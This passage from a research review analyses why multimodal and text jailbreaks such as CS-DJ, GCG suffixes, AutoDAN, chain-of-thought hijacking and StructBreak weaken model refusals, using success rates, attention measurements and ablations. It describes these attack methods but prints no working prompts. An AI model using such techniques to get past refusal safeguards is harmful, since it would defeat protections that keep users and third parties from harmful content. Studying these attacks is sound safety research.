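| None | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% | 14% |
| Blank tiles | 0% | 1% | 13% | 46% | 81% | 28% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0% | 4% | 14% | 64% | 89% | 38% |
| Matching scenes | 0% | 4% | 15% | 60% | 86% | 36% |

The results for the last three models are the study's best evidence that surroundings can weaken refusal. On Gemma, the researchers repeated the main steps with three attempts per request. Shrinking the text made no detectable difference. Adding blank tiles raised success by 9.5 points, and replacing them with photographs added another 7.0. Both gains were very unlikely to be due to chance.

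Even here, overload explains only part of the pattern. Blank tiles give a model almost nothing to process, yet on Gemma they added at least as much as the photographs did. The size of the photographs' effect is also uncertain. It was about 17 points with one attempt per request and 7 with three. A second judge's rates differed from the first judge's by about 2 points for the text alone but 18 points for the version with unrelated photographs. The order of the conditions stayed the same on Gemma, so the surroundings probably do help the attack there, but by an unknown amount.

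GPT-4o refused all of these requests, whatever surrounded them. The full CS-DJ attack succeeded with 28% of the same requests, so clutter alone is not enough on this model without the splitting, the accompanying text or both. Clutter could still strengthen an attack that has already made the model less likely to refuse, which would fit Yang and colleagues' results with split requests.

### Noise, blur and photographs

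Yang and colleagues found that noise barely raised the success rate on GPT-4o, while contrasting photographs more than doubled it. Chen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on six models, keeping the CS-DJ layout and the three question tiles and changing only the nine filler tiles. The last column of the table comes from a further test that paired each request with scenes generated for a different request.

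| Model | Noise | Unrelated photographs | Matching scenes | Mismatched scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 31% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 24% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 85% | 86% | 84% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53% | 46% | 57% | 55% |

On Gemma, the attack's success rate was 32 points higher with noise than with photographs, the reverse of the result on GPT-4o. To find out why, the researchers degraded the photographs. The success rate was 41% with the sharp originals, 55% with heavily blurred versions and 61% with versions scrambled until nothing was recognisable. Tiles of flat colour reached 58%.

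At least for Gemma, this contradicts Yang and colleagues' explanation of their noise result, which was that only pictures with enough information can distract a model. On Gemma, recognisable photographs worked worst, and flat colour, which should distract least, did 17 points better. Noise did better still, so plainness alone doesn't explain the results. The series had no version without filler, so it is unclear whether sharp photographs made Gemma more cautious or the other fillers made it less cautious.

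The GPT-4o results are more directly comparable with the original study. Photographs again did better than noise, but by 7 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12), compared with the 24 points Yang and colleagues found. After a correction for testing three pairs of conditions, the 7-point gap was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two studies used different requests and judges and prepared the photographs differently, and any of these differences could have shrunk the gap. The second study therefore supports the direction of the original result on GPT-4o but gives little reason to expect an effect as large.

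On Qwen, photographs appeared to work better than noise, but the difference was only 0.2 points when the researchers made three attempts per request. On GLM, success stayed between 84% and 86% with noise, photographs and matching scenes, in a test that could have detected a difference of about 6 points. Claude's 0% for noise does not reflect the model's behaviour, because the provider's service returned no usable answer to any of the 313 requests with noise. It also returned no usable answer to 42% of requests with matching scenes and 4% of those with photographs. Excluding the unanswered requests, matching scenes do slightly better than photographs instead of worse, so the Claude results do not show which filler works best.

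Gemma's success rates do not consistently follow either measure of an image's information, the variety of its pixel values or the size of its compressed file. In the images as the models received them, noise had the least variety in pixel values but produced the largest compressed files.

### Pictures that match the request

Chen and colleagues credited only one effect to a single property, and it came from comparing matching and mismatched scenes. An image generator made matching scenes for each harmful request, and the researchers then reassigned the same scenes so that no request kept its own. As a harmless illustration, a tiramisu request would be surrounded first by pictures of layered desserts and then by pictures made for a request about bicycle repair. Across the full set of requests, the kind of picture, number of tiles, file size and variety of pixel values stayed the same, while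 CLIP similarity to the request fell from 0.254 to 0.196.

On Qwen, breaking the link lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.0), from 23.2% to 11.3%, averaged over three attempts per request. With a second judge, the drop was 20.8 points.

Pictures of the forbidden subject made the attack more successful on Qwen, which conflicts with CS-DJ's rule of choosing the pictures least similar to the request. This result agrees with what Reza and colleagues found for a different attack. In both cases, related pictures may have helped the model understand a disguised request.

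Every scene in this test depicted something harmful, so a mismatched scene added a second harmful subject to the image. That extra warning sign, rather than the lost connection, could have caused the drop. The researchers partly addressed this by exchanging scenes only between requests in the same category of harm, and success still fell by 8.9 points. The three-attempt results for ordinary photographs also weigh against this explanation. They imply a success rate of about 14%, much closer to the rate for mismatched scenes than for matching ones, although photographs and generated scenes differ in other ways. The researchers describe a cleaner test, exchanging harmless generated scenes, but did not run it.

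The effect has so far appeared clearly only on Qwen. On the other four models in the main group, the change in success rate ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 4, and none was significant. With 119 requests from a second set, the attack's success rate on Qwen fell by 6 points, but the sample was too small to confirm a change of that size. CS-DJ's rule may therefore weaken the attack on Qwen and make no difference on other models. The standard attack, which uses selected unrelated photographs, succeeded about as often as the version with matching scenes on GPT-4o, Qwen and GLM, and slightly less often on Gemma.

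### White space

The white background around the photographs, which nobody had set out to study, made more difference on Gemma than matching the pictures did on Qwen. The standard CS-DJ composite, which is 84% white, succeeded with 60% of requests on Gemma. When the researchers rebuilt it with photographs from the same pool that filled their tiles completely, the image was 33% white and the success rate was 41%.

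The fuller image did worse by 19 points, whereas it should have done better if visual clutter caused the success. The two versions also differed in how the photographs were cropped and resized, and each request had only one attempt, so the white space may not be the cause. For the other four models in the main group, the difference was 5 points or less in either direction.

Even without a known cause, the gap makes smaller differences harder to interpret. On GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues' contrasting pictures had a success rate 11.2 points higher than their similar pictures. If the way a program fits photographs into tiles can change success by 19 points on one model, two sets of photographs with different shapes or backgrounds might produce different results for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Yang and colleagues' paper does not report measurements that would rule this out.

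### An image with nothing in it

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that a plain image is often not the neutral starting point that all of these comparisons assume. They attached a blank white image to typed requests and tested 17 open models, five of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. The requests included 655 harmful ones and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky.

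Using both kinds of request allowed the researchers to separate a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ the share of harmless ones refused, the refusal threshold is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower threshold means more refusals. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.29 - 0.25) = -0.52$. With the blank image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, and the threshold fell to $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1.85 + 0.65) = -1.25$. An empty picture had made the model much stricter.

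The threshold shifted clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell most in a version of LLaVA-1.5, from 62% to 29%.

Photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. Across the settings, the shift caused by one photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift caused by the blank image, and the average size of the shift was almost identical. Making the image larger or smaller, or using four small ones, did not reverse the direction of the shift in any of the 15 settings that had a clear shift and available results. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of those 15, so the longer input usually did not explain it.

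A photograph gives a model more to interpret than a blank white image does. If interpreting images used up capacity that the model needs for refusal, photographs should have made models consistently more permissive. Overload also makes it hard to explain why models were stricter in ten settings. But the requests were typed and each photograph was a single picture, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect of crowded collages.

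The number of images sometimes changed the size of the effect. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct became about twice as strict with four small blank images as with one larger one, although the total number of image tokens was similar. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with reasoning off, became more permissive with the same change. Adding images can therefore shift two models in opposite directions, even when the images contain nothing distracting.

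These findings appear to conflict with *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, in which Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, but both sets of results can hold if the text matters most and an image still decides many borderline cases. Half of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested refused more than 90% of plainly harmful requests under every image condition, so an image had little room to make them stricter. There is more room with harmless requests that sound risky. Both groups also found that any image made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter.

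Comparing typed questions with questions in a collage does not isolate the effect of clutter in CS-DJ, because the collage version also adds an image. A fair comparison needs a plain image of the same size in both conditions.

### Changing the layout

A different attack is a second check on whether visual complexity matters on GPT-4o. In *Models as Lego Builders*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) split a request into short, harmless-looking labels and placed them in a diagram for the model to complete. They also varied the layout at random to make the image more complex.

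The supplement to *Models as Lego Builders* reports how a more irregular layout affected three attacks. The success rate rose from 7.1% to 8.6% for a later version of FigStep, from 28.6% to 32.9% for an attack that shuffles pieces of the input, and from 62.9% to 67.1% for the diagram attack itself. If the supplement also used the 70 requests from the main paper's ablations, these gains amount to one, three and three extra successes. All three rates rose, but each gain is small enough to be chance. Even if the gain for the diagram attack is real, the irregular layout contributed very little to it, since the attack already succeeded on most requests without it.

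The type of diagram made little difference either. Five types, from a plain table to a pyramid, each succeeded with 45 to 50 of the 70 requests. Adding up to two harmless labels to the diagram raised the number of successes from 41 to 48. The researchers attribute this to distraction, but a gain of seven could also be due to chance. The added labels also concerned ordinary aspects of the same subject, such as its history, so they may have made the diagram look like general research.

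Splitting the request had a much larger effect than any of these visual changes. GPT-4o refused all 70 requests in their plain form, but the attack succeeded on 38 when the researchers typed the labels as text, with no image.

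## Attention and refusal in text-only models

The CS-DJ experiments varied a model's input and counted its harmful answers, so they cannot show whether harmful questions lose attention inside the model. Researchers have studied this more directly in open text-only models, using jailbreaks that surround a request with other text. These jailbreaks do not resemble a collage, but researchers can use them to test whether a request that gets less attention is less likely to trigger a refusal, as the attention account of CS-DJ assumes.

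### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention a harmful request keeps after an attacker adds text to it. They looked at the last token of the input, just before the model starts its answer. For each head in each layer, they divided the request's attention share with the added text by its share without that text:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}$$

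Suppose a head places 40% of its attention on a request for a tiramisu recipe. If added text lowers that share to 32%, the attention rate is 0.8. A drop to 12% would give a rate of 0.3.

Hu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. Their first attack was GCG, which adds a string of seemingly meaningless text after the request and gradually alters it to find a version that makes the model comply. During this process, the median attention rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 on Gemma2-9B. It also fell on the other three models. They call this decline "attention slipping".

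Any added text tends to take some attention from the request, because the weights add up to one, and this could explain why the rate was already below 1 at the start. But the added string always had 60 tokens, so its length cannot explain the further fall to 0.3. The altered tokens must have received higher attention scores relative to the request. In the tiramisu example, the other tokens' scores would have to rise by about 1.2 relative to the request's to cut its share from 32% to 12%. Attention slipping therefore differs from the simplest kind of dilution, in which a request loses attention only because there is more text around it.

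Length alone also did little in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added strings of more than 3,000 tokens to 50 harmful requests. Some strings were random, and an algorithm had optimised the others to make the model comply.

| Model | No added text | Random text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
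| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The random strings may have weakened refusal somewhat on Vicuna and Mistral, but the two Llama models still refused almost everything. If many irrelevant tokens were enough to defeat refusal, the random strings should have worked far better.

Hu and colleagues also found attention slipping with two other methods. AutoDAN surrounds a request with fluent text, often a fictional scene, and many-shot jailbreaking places examples of compliance before it. Because these methods have no clear progression from failure to success, the researchers started with finished prompts and replaced all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the attack text with the letter "x". The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

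Attention and attack success thus change together, but the content of the attack text changes too. A string that pushes the model towards an answer beginning with "Sure" may attract attention because the model draws on it heavily. The string's influence would then overcome refusal, and the request would lose attention as a side effect. The median also covers every head and layer, so it does not show whether attention shifted in the heads that matter for refusal.

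### Long reasoning and the refusal signal

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and the answer's tokens can attend to this reasoning as well as to the prompt. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken refusal. In their account, which they call "refusal dilution", harmful tokens strengthen the refusal signal and harmless ones weaken it, so the signal may become too weak to cause a refusal when most of the context is harmless.

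The first experiment varied the length of reasoning in the open model s1-32B. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its usual length, and 80% when the prompt asked for long, careful reasoning. These large differences are only loosely related to distraction, because the model was reasoning about the harmful request itself. An instruction to work through a problem carefully may also encourage a model to solve it.

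A test of the full attack on GPT-5-mini showed no such trend. With 50 requests, the success rate was 72% (36 successes) at minimal reasoning effort, 76% (38) at low effort and 68% (34) at high effort. These differences could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues note that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the reasoning.

The evidence from Qwen3-14B is more informative because the researchers could examine its activations. They first checked that a refusal direction controls this model's behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues had found for earlier models. Erasing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured how strongly the model's state pointed along that direction:

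$$R = h_{\text{last}} \cdot v_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. A lower $R$ means a weaker refusal signal.

To vary the length, the researchers had the model reason about a harmless puzzle for 47,000 tokens, then removed text from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens. The harmful request and the puzzle stayed the same. In the later layers, $R$ fell as the reasoning grew longer, both for plainly worded requests and for requests inside a role-play template. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but smaller decline between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

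This comparison controls for the wording of the request, which the experiment on s1-32B did not fully do. But the researchers measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model reached the harmful request. The signal may have been weak because the model was still processing the puzzle, and it could have recovered once the model reached the request.

A drop in the refusal signal also does not show whether a jailbreak works by distraction or persuasion, because either should lower the signal. The separate harmfulness signal could help to tell them apart, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure it.

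They did measure attention, by comparing the weight on the harmful part of the prompt, $H$, with the weight on the puzzle, $P$:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a relative decline of about 17%. Adding tokens would not by itself lower the ratio. If a head places 10% of its attention on the request and 50% on the puzzle, the ratio is 0.2. If extra reasoning halves both shares, to 5% and 25%, the ratio is still 0.2. The measured decline must therefore come from a change in the attention scores or in how different heads contribute to the total, which makes the name "refusal dilution" somewhat misleading for this result.

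Because of limited computer memory, the researchers measured attention only for reasoning of up to 4,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the longest text used for the refusal signal. Most of the decline in refusal therefore has no matching attention data. The researchers also mapped attention in ten successful attacks and found that the first tokens of the harmful answers attended mostly to the harmless reasoning. They did not compare these results with refused attempts, in which the long reasoning may have received just as much attention.

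### What happened when researchers removed attention heads

Zhao and colleagues came closer to a causal test by disabling some of Qwen3-14B's attention heads. They selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer, disabled them and measured the refusal signal again. As a control, they disabled 60 randomly chosen heads.

Disabling the selected heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random ones. According to one caption, harmful and harmless instructions became indistinguishable along the refusal direction. Disabling the selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than disabling those in later layers. The researchers take this as a sign that attention begins to shift before the model settles on a refusal.

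The paper presents these effects only as curves of the refusal signal across layers, without effect sizes or confidence intervals. It also gives two different numbers of heads, 60 in the description of the experiment and 6 in captions for the comparisons with random heads and between layers. The two numbers could refer to different experiments, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The ablation is better evidence than a correlation. It indicates that the heads whose attention shifts during long reasoning help produce the refusal signal. It does not establish that the shift in attention weakens refusal during an attack, because disabling a head removes everything the head does, including any work unrelated to the request. The researchers also did not report how often the model complied with the heads disabled. A more direct test would restore the heads' attention to the request during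 long reasoning and check whether the model refused again.

Some attention heads may also work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traced how individual heads contribute to refusal in reasoning models and found a small fraction with a strong negative effect, termed "refusal suppression heads". A model could therefore attend to a request and build up a refusal signal, but still fail to refuse because these heads suppress the signal. A lower refusal signal could result from this suppression, from a lack of attention to the request, or from both.

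### Suffixes that capture attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines why some GCG suffixes, the strings that GCG places after a request, work on far more requests than others do. The researchers generated 1,200 suffixes, each optimised against a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests, using Gemma2-2B as their main model. Most suffixes also worked on more than 2% of the other requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

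The researchers first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the answer. A chat model receives a few formatting tokens between the user's text and its own answer. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the researchers prevented these tokens from attending to the suffix, and almost every attack then failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, only occasionally stopped an attack. With the formatting tokens still blocked, most attacks failed even when the researchers supplied a compliant opening, so the suffix does more than get the model to start with "Sure".

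The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. The researchers copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These interventions are strong evidence that the attack depends on the information reaching a few tokens just before the answer.

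To measure what each part of the prompt contributes there, Ben-Tov and colleagues used both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. If $c_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ to the last formatting token, summed over heads, and $Y$ is the total from all tokens, the dominance of a group $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} c_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

If the request contributes (1, 1) and the suffix contributes (3, −1), the total is (4, 0). The request's dominance is 4/16, or 0.25, and the suffix's is 12/16, or 0.75. The scores for all parts of the input add up to one. Because the measure includes the vectors, it is a better guide to influence than the weights alone.

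The GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the dominance of other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks and ordinary instructions about style. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the attention output, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes with greater dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62).

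The relationship persisted when the researchers considered only prompts that the model had refused, so any difference in how a model processes its input when it is about to comply rather than refuse cannot fully explain it. When the researchers optimised suffixes partly for the attention they attracted, the suffixes' average success rate rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

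It is less clear whether the attack succeeds because the request loses influence or because the suffix gains it. When the researchers blocked attention to the suffix, the softmax redistributed the freed weight among the remaining tokens, including the request. Copying the attention output from a successful attack likewise carried over both the suffix's influence and the request's loss of influence.

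Another experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues separates the effect of the suffix's contribution from that of lost attention to the request a little better. The researchers reduced the largest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens to a tenth of their size. They did this after the softmax, so the attention weights on the request did not directly increase. On prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, success fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on general tests dropped by about two percentage points at most. Weakening the suffix's contribution was apparently enough to stop many attacks, although the request's relative share of the attention output would also have risen. Lowering the request's contribution without adding a suffix would test lost attention more cleanly, but the researchers did not try it.

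An algorithm selects these suffixes for their effect on the model's answer, whereas CS-DJ selects its filler pictures by their CLIP similarity, before the target model sees them. There is no reason to assume that ordinary photographs capture attention as strongly as the suffixes do.

### Harmful words in the prompt and in the reasoning

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B. The researchers made 100 attempts using role play, fictional scenarios and reasoning-based prompts. People judged the answers, rating 42 attempts as successful and 58 as failed.

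The researchers then calculated what share of the answer's attention to the prompt fell on harmful words, averaged over layers, heads and answer tokens. They did the same for the answer's attention to the model's reasoning. Successful attempts tended to have a lower share for the prompt and a higher share for the reasoning than failed ones. In one failed attempt, harmful words received 4.3% of the attention to the prompt and 0.7% of the attention to the reasoning. In one successful attempt, the figures were 2.7% and 6.8%. Two other open models had the same general pattern.

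The lower share for the prompt fits the idea that models fail to refuse when they pay less attention to harmful words. The length of the prompts may also have contributed, since a long fictional scene contains more harmless words, which could lower the share for the harmful ones even if the model processed them the same way. Hu and colleagues kept the length fixed in their main experiment, whereas Lin and colleagues compared prompts that differed in wording and structure.

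Another problem is that Lin and colleagues measured attention while the model was writing its answer, when it had already begun to comply or refuse. A refusal often mentions what the model will not do, so its tokens may attend to the harmful words in the prompt. The tokens of a compliant answer may attend more to a plan the model has already written in its reasoning. The difference in attention could therefore result from the decision to refuse rather than cause it.

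The higher share for the reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model did not notice the harmful content. In the successful attempts, harmful words were prominent in the text from which the model wrote its answer. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model has to return to these words repeatedly to work towards the harmful goal. The model was still processing the words, but it may not have recognised that the request was harmful, because a model can attend to a harmful word without making that judgement.

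The researchers also used the attention pattern to guide an automated search for jailbreaks. On Qwen3-8B, this search succeeded with 96% of requests, compared with 88% when guided by a judge's harmfulness score and 82% when guided only by a record of success or failure. The pattern evidently helps identify prompts that are likely to work. These results do not establish that lower attention to the prompt caused the successes, because the search also rewarded higher attention to harmful words in the reasoning and changed the prompts' wording to achieve both.

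Attention to the prompt can be only loosely related to whether a jailbreak succeeds. In one published example, an early revision cut the share of attention on harmful words from 7.3% to 3.6%, lower than in the failed attempt described above, but the model did not comply until after another revision.

### Role play lowers attention too

Low attention to a harmful request is not good evidence of distraction on its own, because the measurements include attacks that rely on pretence. AutoDAN's prompts often present the request as part of a story, and attention fell with them as it did with GCG. The 100 attempts on Qwen3-8B also included role play and fiction, and ten of the seventeen kinds of revision in the later search were persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or appealing to emotion. In Gemma 3 12B, a picture of an authorization document lowered attention to harmful words without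 any clutter.

A model's attention to a request can fall for ordinary reasons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pastry chef in a novel, and then asks for a tiramisu recipe. The chatbot has to use the instructions about the character and scene to write a suitable answer, so they will probably take up attention that would otherwise have gone to the request. It may still recognise that the user wants a dessert recipe.

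Evidence favours one explanation over another only if the first makes the evidence more likely. In terms of probabilities, the relevant quantity is

$$\frac{P(\text{low attention} \mid \text{distraction})}{P(\text{low attention} \mid \text{persuasion})}$$

If successful jailbreaks of both kinds usually reduce attention to the request, this ratio is close to 1, and low attention is weak evidence of which kind occurred. Hu and colleagues describe attention slipping as universal across jailbreaks, based on three methods and four models. If they are right, the finding may be important for understanding how refusal fails in general, but it cannot be used to show that distraction was the reason in any particular case.

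### Whether attention weights explain a refusal

Low attention to a request is a good explanation for a failed refusal only if attention weights reflect what influences the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) explains that Jain and Wallace compared the weights with other measures, including how much removing a word changed the output. The weights did not consistently agree with this measure, so a request might receive little attention and still have a large effect on the answer.

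Wiegreffe and Pinter question whether attention has to agree with other measures to count as an explanation. They propose further tests, including whether the attention weights remain useful when a simpler network has to use them. On this view, attention slipping could be a reasonable explanation of a jailbreak even if the jailbreak can also be described in other ways.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, describes a method for training models to place little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A harmful request can therefore receive a low attention weight and still have a strong influence. Nobody trained the models in the jailbreak studies this way, so the example shows only that this is possible, not that it happened in those models.

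The review points out that the classifiers in this debate mostly had a single attention mechanism. In a transformer, information can take more routes. A later token can take up information from the request in an early layer, and the answer can draw on that token without attending to the request directly. The attention rate in *Attention Slipping* counts only direct attention from the last token, so it misses this route. Every successful jailbreak must leave some route open, direct or indirect, because the model needs information about the request to give a relevant harmful answer.

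Jain and Wallace's objection applies most to the work of Hu and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues, because their main evidence is attention weights. It applies much less to the study by Ben-Tov and colleagues, because they measured contributions to the model's state and then intervened on them. The study by Zhao and colleagues falls in between, because they chose heads by their attention weights but tested them by disabling them.

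Gao and colleagues measured how much removing each token changed the model's preference for starting its answer with "Sure" or "Sorry". They describe the result as a shift in attention, although this method does not use attention weights. When the model received one harmful question on its own, a few words that revealed the aim contributed strongly to refusal. With the optimised string added, the whole question had little effect, and the string pushed the model towards compliance. This is more direct evidence that a request can lose influence over refusal, but it comes from a single example and a string that an algorithm had optimised to produce that result.

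## Attention and refusal in multimodal models

Yang and colleagues support their claim about attention with one direct observation inside a model. They ran Hades and CS-DJ on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open multimodal model, and mapped its attention to the image as it produced the first token of its answer. The maps show attention concentrating on the harmful content under Hades and spreading across the composite image under CS-DJ. Other researchers have since measured attention and refusal signals in open models more systematically, though mostly with other attacks.

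### The attention map and the model it came from

The comparison is a single pair of maps without any numbers, so it does not show how typical they are. The layout of the two images could also account for the difference. A Hades image shows one harmful scene, whereas CS-DJ puts text in three tiles and directs the model to all of them, so attention would cover more of the image even if the model were not distracted. Comparing a refused CS-DJ attempt with a successful one would be more informative, because the layout would be the same in both.

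CS-DJ also had its smallest advantage over Hades on this model. Yang and colleagues ran each attack once with 750 requests.

| Category (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) | Hades | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to animals | 14.00% | 19.33% |
| Finance | 72.00% | 83.33% |
| Privacy | 64.67% | 65.33% |
| Self-harm | 24.00% | 40.00% |
| Violence | 69.33% | 71.33% |
| Average | 48.80% | 55.87% |

The lead of 7 points, or 53 requests, is probably not due to chance. But on the four closed-source models, Yang and colleagues found leads of 25 to 55 points. They suggest that closed-source models have had more effective safety training. This is plausible because a model that already complies with half of the Hades requests leaves less room for a lead.

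It also makes the map less useful as evidence. Hades succeeded nearly half the time on this model even though, according to the map, attention rested on the harmful content, so attending to the harm did not reliably lead to refusal. For privacy, Hades and CS-DJ differed by one request out of 150. The map comes from a model on which the two attacks had similar success rates, and there is no such map for the models on which CS-DJ did far better.

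### How much attention the questions receive

If clutter works by hiding the questions, the questions should receive less attention in conditions where the attack succeeds more often. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 4B, using all 313 requests and the different kinds of filler from their earlier comparison. They measured the share of image attention that fell on the three question tiles, adjusting for the number of image tokens and the area of the tiles. Since there were twelve tiles in total, evenly spread attention would give the question tiles a share of 0.25.

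On Qwen, the question tiles received 0.39 to 0.47 of the attention. At a share of 0.43, each of the three question tiles gets about 0.143 and each of the nine filler tiles about 0.063, so a question tile gets more than twice as much attention as a filler tile. On Gemma, the share was 0.243 to 0.256, almost exactly the 0.25 expected from an even split. The adjustment may matter here, because the raw ratio of attention on questions to attention on filler was 0.30 to 0.45, close to the 3/9 expected from the number of tiles alone.

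The question tiles' share of attention did not follow the attack's success rate on either model. When the researchers replaced matching scenes with mismatched ones on Qwen, the attack succeeded about half as often, but the share changed by only 0.0017. On Gemma, success ranged from 41% with photographs to 73% with noise, while the share varied by no more than 0.013. On average, the more effective filler did not work by drawing attention away from the questions.

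An average could still hide a relevant change, for example if a few heads attended less to the harmful words while total attention to the tile stayed the same. The probe also had no version without filler, so it cannot show how much the presence of any filler reduces attention to the questions.

*SafePTR* (2025), which analysed image jailbreaks layer by layer, reports that a small fraction of harmful tokens caused much of the shift away from safe behaviour, and that a few early-middle layers were especially vulnerable to them. This is another difficulty for the distraction account, which requires the harmful content to have too little influence on the model. In that analysis, the harmful tokens helped the jailbreak because their influence was strong.

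### Attention drawn away from the system prompt

A model might also overlook its instructions rather than the harmful request. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *StructBreak* that an attack using structurally complex images works because interpreting the structure takes up limited attention and leaves too little for the system prompt.

The researchers examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision at the first token of the answer, averaging over the heads in each layer. They measured the attention shares of the system prompt and the image, and calculated how evenly the model spread its attention weights $a_k$ over the $N$ tokens in the context:

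$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k \log a_k$$

This normalised entropy is 1 if every token gets the same weight and 0 if one token gets all of it. With four tokens and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 0.68. If the first two tokens swap weights, the entropy stays the same, although the first token has lost six sevenths of its attention. A token can therefore lose most of its attention without the attention becoming more dispersed.

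In Qwen, the system prompt's share of attention similarly fell to near zero in almost every layer, and in the earliest layers the image received up to about six times as much attention as the system prompt. In layers 0 to 5, attention entropy was lower than for the comparison inputs, which included typed text and text in images. Luo and colleagues call the effect "safety attention dissipation", but lower entropy means that attention in these layers became more concentrated, not more dispersed.

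The entropy rose again in Qwen's later layers. In Llama's deep layers, it was higher than for harmful text, which looks like dispersal. The researchers interpret low entropy as attention focused on the structure and high entropy as attention spread out by interpreting it. Their account fits either result, so the entropy measurements do not really test it.

Part of the early drop may also come from dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the input length. A model that divides its attention evenly among 10 tokens has a normalised entropy of $\log 10/\log 100 = 0.5$ in an input of 100 tokens, but only 0.33 in an input of 1,000. A large image adds many tokens, so it can lower the normalised entropy even if the model attends to the same number of tokens.

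StructBreak had a success rate of 95% on GPT-5, compared with the 9.73% that Jia and colleagues measured for CS-DJ. The test conditions favoured StructBreak. Luo and colleagues kept only images that had already got past one of three test models, including GPT-5, and they allowed up to three attempts per image.

StructBreak's results for plain requests also suggest a lenient test. GPT-5 complied with 33% of these requests and GPT-4o with 30%. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of plain requests, and Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 2.17% on GPT-5 across the many framings and pictures in MMJailBench. Thirty of StructBreak's 100 requests asked for legal, financial or health advice, which models often give, and this could explain much of the high baseline. People who rechecked 300 answers agreed with the automated judge on nearly all of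 them, so the choice of requests and the scoring rules are more likely causes than random errors by the judge.

The results of simplifying the images fit poorly with gradual overload. In a test with 50 requests, reducing the structure to about a quarter of its original size changed the success rate by 4 points or less on four of the six models. The rate fell by 14 points on GPT-5 and rose on the remaining model. It collapsed only after a more drastic reduction. Luo and colleagues conclude that the attack needs a certain level of complexity, but most of the complexity was evidently unnecessary on most models.

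### Restoring the lost attention

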